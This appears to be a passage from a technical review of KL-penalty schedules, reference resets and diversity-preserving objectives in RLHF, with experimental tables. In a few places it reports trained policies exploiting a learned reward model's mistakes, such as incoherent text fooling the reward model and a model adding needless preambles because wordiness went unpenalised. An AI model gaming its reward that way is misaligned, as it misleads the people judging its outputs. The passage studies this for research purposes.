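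The reward came from automatic checks, not human preferences. Correct queries all receive the same 2.0 points for returning the right rows, which is close to the case where annealing has the best theoretical support. They can also receive up to 0.5 points for how closely their columns match those of a reference answer. If a correct query and the reference answer use five columns between them and share only four, the query loses 0.1 points. This loss is 20 times the highest β in the schedule, so before GRPO rescales the rewards, the target distribution would give this query almost no probability. Slowing the loss of entropy would not change the reward's preference for queries that use the reference answer's columns.

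### A falling penalty compared with a constant one

Ackermann and colleagues made this comparison with a learned reward, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of summaries. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained the policy on the smaller model's scores. Finally, they used the gold model to evaluate the results, which shows whether the policy improved or only exploited the smaller model's mistakes.

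The schedule divided training into rounds, set the KL coefficient to β/i in round i, and kept the original reference model throughout. The coefficient therefore falls by half after the first round but by only 17% after the fifth. This fits the theory of slow annealing, in which the coefficient has to fall more gradually as it gets smaller.

The schedule scored notably better than a constant β under the gold model, but it did worse than reference resets, which keep β fixed and replace the reference after each round. In ideal training, both methods have the same sequence of targets.

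This is the best evidence that annealing can improve RLHF, but the improvement is in quality. The gold model scores one summary at a time, so a policy that always wrote the same excellent summary of a post would score highly. There is also no theoretical reason to expect more variety from this schedule. With a learned reward, the target usually narrows as β falls, so a schedule that helped the policy follow its target could have raised the gold score while reducing diversity.

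Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, also included constant coefficients, but their penalty has a different purpose. It pulls the policy towards a stronger teacher model instead of its own starting point. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and set

β = max(0.005 − 0.00005·step, 0.001).

The coefficient reaches 0.001 at step 80 and stays there until training ends at step 280. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

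| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | 54.6% |
| Teacher only | 56.1% |
| Reward and teacher, β = 0.002 | 56.8% |
| Reward and teacher, falling β | 57.2% |

The falling coefficient did better than the constant one on five of the six sets, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and worse on the sixth by 1.1. Differences this small could come from random variation between runs or from the average strength of the penalty. The falling β averages about 0.0016 over the whole run, and Xu and colleagues tried constants of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, but none between 0.001 and 0.002.

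Xu and colleagues also tracked training reward and response length. When β was held at 0.005, responses grew quickly, many hit the length limit, and reward was lower. At 0.001, the model made too little use of the teacher. When β fell during training, responses were about as long as those at 0.002, but fewer were cut off. They did not measure how many different solutions the model could find.

Even a large gain in KDRL would be weak evidence about annealing in RLHF, because a high β early in training has a different effect there. In KDRL it moves the student towards a better model, so the student learns from the teacher before the reward dominates training, while in RLHF it keeps the policy close to a reference that it already matches. A teacher can also introduce kinds of answer that the student rarely gave, whereas the RLHF reference can only preserve what the policy began with.

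### Replacing the reference as well

Resets also weaken the pull of the original model, and Ackermann and colleagues tested them much more widely than the schedule. They tuned β separately for each method. The table shows how often a model's answer beat a reference answer. The gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the instruction-following answers.

| Task | Model | Constant β | Resets |
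|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped greatly in three of the four summarisation experiments. On instruction-following, they made little difference for the two smaller models and did worse than a constant penalty for the largest. The schedule's second place on one task with one model therefore doesn't show how it ranks in general.

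In a direct test of the reset equivalence, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with a constant β of 0.06 and with resets at β = 0.3, which in ideal training should reach the same target after five rounds. By step 1,200, the two runs had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher under the gold model. The path of training therefore affected the resulting policy, so annealing could also affect diversity, in either direction.

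Their explanation is that the reward model makes fewer exploitable mistakes in flat regions, where a slight change in the policy barely changes its reward. They take small gradients as a sign of such regions. The gradient grew sharply at the start of each round and shrank after the reward levelled off, and as it shrank, the small reward model's predictions agreed better with the gold model's. A reset holds the policy near the flat region it has just found, whereas a schedule keeps pulling it towards the original reference, though more and more weakly. Longer rounds also gave better results, which fits this account. The supporting proof assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete.

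Part of the gap between the schedule and the resets could also come from a detail of the code. Ackermann and colleagues added TRL's standard KL estimate to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. If this is the common estimate that Tang and Munos criticised, its gradient moves the policy towards the forward-KL optimum, β·π_ref/(Λ − r). Two rounds with a reset would then multiply the reference by two such factors, while halving β with the original reference would multiply it by only one, so the schedule and the resets would have had different targets.

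The same problem affects *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's study of prolonged training, because its loss uses this estimate. KDRL avoids the problem by using half the squared log-ratio. When Xu and colleagues switched KDRL to the faulty estimate, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell by 1.4 points.

NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, in eight consecutive runs. They kept β at 0.0001 and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They introduced resets because the KL term increasingly dominated the loss as training went on. The term can be large despite the small coefficient because its estimate contains the ratio π_ref/π, which can be enormous. If the policy samples a token that is 22,000 times more likely under the reference model than under the policy, that token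 adds 2.2 to the penalty at β = 0.0001.

The clearest test of a reset came after the first run. Continuing that run unchanged led to a sudden drop in scores on programming problems, while restarting with a new reference model and the same settings led to further improvement. The restart also cleared the optimiser's stored state, so that state, rather than the old reference model, may have caused the drop. Some later resets coincided with new training data, changes to the reward or more samples per prompt, so their effects can't be separated from those of the other changes.

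Ackermann and colleagues dispute NVIDIA's reason for resetting. They argue that if a dominant KL term were the only problem, starting with a smaller β or lowering β when progress stops should work as well as resetting. Neither matched resets in their summarisation experiments. But those experiments used a learned reward, which a policy can exploit, while most of NVIDIA's rewards came from automatic checks, so resets may help for different reasons in the two settings.

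*Scaling Up RL* measured diversity only by entropy and did not count different correct answers to the same problem. In a separate comparison, entropy dropped early and stayed low without a KL penalty. A constant β of 0.0001 slowed the drop, as did DAPO's looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus. None of these runs lowered β over time.

*DROPOUT-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) changed both the KL coefficient and the reference model. It studies COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons through internal numerical states instead of words. Repeated attempts at a question are then identical, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Jung made the attempts differ with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

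The coefficient followed the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update:

β(t) = 0.005·η_t/η_max.

Both rose for 200 steps and then declined over the rest of the 3,000-step run. Jung argues that under a constant β, the penalty always pulls the policy towards the reference, and the policy eventually stalls where this pull cancels the reward. Lowering β moves that point further from the reference. This was meant to let the policy travel further, as was setting a new reference every 500 steps.

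In Jung's experiment, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 27.3% to 29.0%, but no run kept the KL coefficient constant, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the schedule. Jung measured variety by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts. This spread reflects whether a group contains both right and wrong answers, so it would be zero for a group of 32 different correct solutions.

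Tying β to the learning rate also makes it harder to follow the target closely. The target depends on 1/β, which changes fastest when β is nearly zero, and by then the updates are very small too. Mandt and colleagues had a similar problem with slow cooling in their topic models.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study that trains on preference rewards, compares an annealed β with a constant one at equal reward or equal KL, and counts distinct answers. Such a study could be in the appendix of a paper on another topic, as Ackermann and colleagues' schedule is.

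The closest existing experiment is d'Aliberti and colleagues' sweep of constant KL coefficients, which used verifiable rewards. Every run had the same number of updates and new samples, so a run that lowered β from 0.3 to 0.001 could be added without changing the design.

Their results also indicate which tasks would make a useful test of annealing. On meal planning, a constant β of 0.3 preserved much more diversity than replay (0.93 against 0.56) and had a slightly higher pass@8, so annealing has little room to improve on it. On algebra, replay reached a pass@8 of 82%, compared with 21% for the same constant β. Lowering β might recover much of that accuracy, but diversity was only 0.10, so there is almost none to preserve. A better test would use problems that the reference policy usually gets wrong but can solve in many different ways, because a high β would then greatly reduce accuracy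 and a low β could lose much of that variety.

The human-preference version of the experiment could use Ackermann and colleagues' gold model to compare schedules at equal quality. It would also need several random seeds for each schedule and a way to sort summaries or stories into distinct kinds.

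## Does changing the objective preserve more diversity than a schedule?

If the target distribution G_β is too narrow, changing the objective can widen it, but a schedule can at best help training reach it. For example, if the reference policy favours one of two equally good answers 15 to 1, the target keeps that ratio at every β, so no schedule can make the target an even split.

Experiments with other objectives therefore test the explanation for lost diversity as well as the proposed fix. They don't isolate the cause, because a new objective can also counteract the drift towards common answers during training. Kruszewski and colleagues give the rival explanation, that a mode-seeking fit misses parts of the target distribution.

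### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards but not the rest of the training algorithm. It processes each batch of sampled answers in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold τ. Answers with a reward of at least τ count as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one with the highest probability under the reference policy. This is the anchor, z.
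3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Keep the other rewards as they are, and train as usual.

The replacement gives a bonus to good answers that the reference policy rarely produces. Before normalisation, a good answer's weight in the target is now

π_ref(y)·exp(r(z)/β + log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every good answer has the same probability in the target, and the 15-to-1 pair becomes 1 to 1 at any β. This takes a bonus of only β·log 15, or 0.027 at β = 0.01. When all good answers earn the same reward, MARA gives them the same target proportions as Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing does with γ = β.

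MARA's effect depends heavily on the threshold. The table applies MARA to the earlier example of four answers with rewards 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 0, at β = 0.02.

| Threshold | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (wrong) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 1.10 |
| τ = 1.05 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 1.10 |
| τ = 1.0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 1.03 |
| τ = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.78 |

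If the threshold is too high, MARA changes nothing, and if it is too low, wrong answers become as likely as right ones. Even at τ = 1.0, answer 3's higher reward has no effect under MARA, which helps if the extra 0.1 is a reward model error but hurts if answer 3 really is better. In this example, ordinary training at β = 0.1 has the same average reward as MARA, 1.03, and nearly the same entropy, 1.08 nats against 1.10, so MARA adds almost nothing that a larger constant β wouldn't. Its advantage is much greater when the rewards are equal and the reference policy is lopsided.

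MARA also removes some of the reference policy's protection against nonsense. For a good answer, the new reward minus the KL penalty is

r(z) + β·log π_ref(z) − β·log π(y),

which no longer contains π_ref(y). This works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. Suppose an incoherent text fools the reward model and earns the same reward as a good answer that the reference policy is a million times more likely to give. The ordinary target keeps the million-to-one ratio, while MARA's target makes the two texts equally likely.

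Giving every text equal probability favours kinds of answer that can be worded in more ways. If one kind has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first gets 100 times as much probability. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so MARA's target could favour them.

### Tests of MARA

#### Choosing between 1 and 2

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model gave it in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They used several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only 1 or only 2. With MARA, the model learned the format in many runs and still gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

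The ordinary target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the base model favoured 1, but not by how much, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the target predicts. If the base model gave 1 three times as often as 2, for example, a policy that matched the target would still give 2 a quarter of the time.

However, most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, so some ended on 2. The target never favours 2, so those runs missed it. At least part of the collapse was therefore a failure of training. MARA's success doesn't prove that a narrow target was the main problem, because its bonus also opposes drift by favouring whichever good answer the policy gives less often.

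#### Creative chat

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model. This kind of reward has no natural threshold, so they set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. To test the models, they sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate set and judged quality with a different reward model.

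| Model | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The number of distinct answers estimates how many different ideas the ten responses contain. MARA with reverse KL raised it by 0.26 over RLOO, about one standard error, so the gain could be chance. The forward-KL version raised it by 0.74, which is more convincing. However, the proof that good answers become equally likely covers only reverse KL.

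Semantic diversity did not improve, and with reverse KL it was the lowest of all the models. GX-Chen and colleagues say MARA improves diversity without reducing quality, which fits the test rewards but not the semantic diversity results.

The experiment also left little room for improvement on distinct answers, because ordinary RLOO had lost only 0.13 of them relative to the base model.

Any method that spreads probability over high-scoring answers depends on what the reward model scores highly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a single model that can give either one confident answer or a varied set. GLM-4-9B, one of the models trained this way, learned to add needless preambles such as "As a model..." because the reward model didn't penalise wordiness. Removing the preambles raised its quality score on a test of novelty from 2.74 to 3.30.

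#### Drug design

In the third test, a language model wrote molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined a simulation of how well each molecule binds to a protein, its similarity to known drugs, a limit on certain hydrogen atoms and a check that chemists could make it. One task, SYNTH, allowed chemists to use any reactions to make the molecule, while the harder task, ALL-AMIDE, allowed only one common type.

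GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this problem. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and the table gives averages over five runs. Yield is the number of different molecules found with a reward above the cut-off. Circles measures broader diversity by counting how many of those molecules are structurally far apart.

| Task and cut-off | Yield, REINVENT | Yield, MARA | Circles, REINVENT | Circles, MARA |
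|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA raised the yield by 4–12% but did not consistently find a broader range of structures. Yield counts everything found throughout a run, so it doesn't measure how varied the final model's outputs are.

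These results use one value of σ, which weights the reward against the pretrained model in REINVENT, much as 1/β does. Across three values of σ, MARA had the higher yield in 9 of 12 comparisons. On ALL-AMIDE with the 0.85 cut-off, doubling σ raised ordinary REINVENT's yield from 1,098 to 1,488, a bigger gain than switching to MARA gave, though results at the higher setting varied widely between runs. Choosing a better constant coefficient can therefore raise yield as much as changing the objective.

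### Giving entropy its own weight

The KL penalty encourages the policy to spread out and also pulls it towards the reference. Slocum and colleagues give these two effects separate weights in Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

E_π[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E_π[log π_ref(y)].

Here α is the weight on entropy (unrelated to the α for typicality bias). Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective, and a larger α amounts to adding an entropy bonus with η = α − β. The optimal policy is therefore the target already given for such a bonus:

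π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α) ∝ G_β(y)^(β/α).

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to programming agents.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on the reference model's probabilities for whole responses. If the ratio is 2 and the reference favours one of two equally good answers 15 to 1, the trained model favours it 3.9 to 1. If the reference favours neither answer and raters split 60–40 between them, the trained model splits 88–12 at β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, compared with 98–2 under the ordinary objective.

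Unlike MARA, this method also flattens the probabilities of bad answers. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one wrong one, and the reference model gives the right one 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and β = 0.1, the ordinary target distribution gives the right answer 99.6% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to about 94%.

When rewards differ, a larger β may produce much of the same effect. In the four-answer example, β = 0.02 and α = 0.04 give an average reward of 1.079 and an entropy of 0.66 nats. An ordinary target with β = 0.033 gives the same average reward and an entropy of 0.65 nats.

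Raising entropy above that of G_β at equal reward also increases the KL divergence from the reference, because G_β is closer to the reference than any other policy with at least its average reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy while requiring the policy to earn at least as much reward as the RLHF policy and stay at least as close to the reference. If the RLHF policy has reached G_β, no other policy meets both requirements. The method can therefore add diversity only if RLHF training has not reached G_β or if the limits on reward and KL are looser.

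#### Results on chat and mathematics

Slocum and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in their experiments. They used a loss like DPO's, which compares a preferred response y with a rejected one y′ and increases

log σ(α·log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β·log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]),

where σ is the logistic function. They kept β at 0.1 and trained versions of Mistral-7B with α/β from 1 to 11. They then compared these models with an ordinary DPO model sampled at temperatures above 1. They measured diversity over 16 responses to each of 500 prompts.

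Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than plain temperature scaling in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six, it also beat methods that raise the temperature but exclude unlikely tokens. In one example, the models wrote short stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but produced many strings that weren't words. Training with α/β = 2 also gave more varied stories, with far fewer errors.

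On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best at the easy and medium levels. With 128 attempts at the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

Extra diversity helps most on hard problems, because a model given many attempts can still solve easy ones despite a lower success rate. If its chance of solving an easy problem falls from 50% to 40% per attempt, it will still almost certainly solve the problem within 128 attempts. Raising its chance on a hard problem from 0.1% to 0.2% per attempt increases its chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts from 12% to 23%.

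#### Why training differs from a higher sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature needs no new training, but small errors add up over a long response. Suppose a model chooses a sensible token 99.9% of the time and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 10,000 nonsensical ones. At a temperature of 1.4, it picks a nonsensical token about 9% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues point out that a temperature on whole responses preserves their order of probability, while a temperature on each token can change it. This doesn't fully explain why their models stay fluent, because bad responses can each be unlikely and still take up much of the probability when there are so many of them. If earlier tokens had no effect on later ones, the two kinds of temperature would be identical, and the optimal policy at α/β = 1.4 would produce as much nonsense as sampling each token at that temperature.

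The training method is a more likely explanation. It starts from a fluent model and only compares pairs of written responses, so it may increase the variety of sensible text without reaching the flatter target. If so, adding the same entropy weight to reinforcement learning could produce much less fluent text.

### Rewarding novelty

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the KL penalty and adds a bonus for unfamiliar contexts. A small network learns to predict the language model's next internal state from the current state and the chosen token. Its prediction error is large in unfamiliar contexts and shrinks as training revisits them, so it measures novelty. The language model gets no bonus for a token that was already its most likely choice. The method also normalises the bonuses within each response, so they need not shrink as the predictions improve.

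The table shows the results for summarising Reddit posts. Diversity is the share of distinct n-grams in ten summaries of the same post.

| Model | Diversity before RLHF | Diversity after RLHF | Diversity with curiosity | Reward, RLHF | Reward with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
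| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

Diversity rose in all four models with no loss of reward. Raising a constant β in the same study also increased diversity but lowered the reward. This is closer to the comparison needed to test annealing. However, the study used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies, so equal reward may not mean equal quality.

The curiosity bonus recovered 8–51% of the n-gram diversity that RLHF had removed, but only 6–18% of the semantic diversity. This makes sense because the bonus rewards unusual tokens, and different wording can express the same idea.

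### Fitting a known distribution directly

When the desired distribution is already known, supervised fine-tuning can fit it by minimizing forward KL, with no reward model and no β to choose. For example, a model that simulates survey respondents should give each answer as often as people do, so it can be fine-tuned on their answers.

Skobelev and colleagues measure the chance that two answers to the same question match, which they call the collision probability. They prove that the model q and the target population p differ in this probability by at most √KL(p‖q). A forward KL of 0.01 therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points. If two people gave the same answer 25% of the time, two samples from the model would match at most 35% of the time.

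In the survey experiments described earlier, the four models needed about 3,000 training examples to bring the median ratio of model to human collisions within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could reduce diversity. One model started close to the human level, but early in fine-tuning it repeated answers 2.2 times as often as people did on a survey of US adults, before it recovered.

They also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems, measuring similarity by the structure of each program. Before fine-tuning, two of the models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level, so more diversity is not always the right goal.

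A matching collision rate doesn't guarantee a matching distribution. If 80% of people choose yes, a model that outputs no 80% of the time has the same collision rate. Direct fitting needs many samples from the desired distribution. These exist for survey answers but not for good answers that people haven't yet written, and finding such answers is one reason to use reinforcement learning.

### Comparing a new objective with annealing

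None of these experiments anneals β. They compare new objectives against a constant β, ordinary sampling or supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a new objective preserves more diversity than a schedule.

In theory, MARA has a clear advantage over a schedule when good answers earn equal rewards but the reference policy favours one of them, because even a perfect schedule only keeps their probability ratio under the reference policy. Inverse probability scaling with a KL penalty gives a ratio between that one and equal probabilities, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

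Comparing MARA with annealing on the task of choosing between 1 and 2 would take little compute. One would first measure how often the base model gives each number, then train separate models with a constant β, an annealed β and MARA. Suppose the base model gives 1 in 80% of its valid answers. If the annealed runs ended near 80–20 while the constant runs collapsed, annealing would have prevented the collapse during training, and the remaining imbalance would come from the target. If the annealed runs also collapsed and MARA's did not, the schedule would have failed to preserve even the diversity that its target allows.
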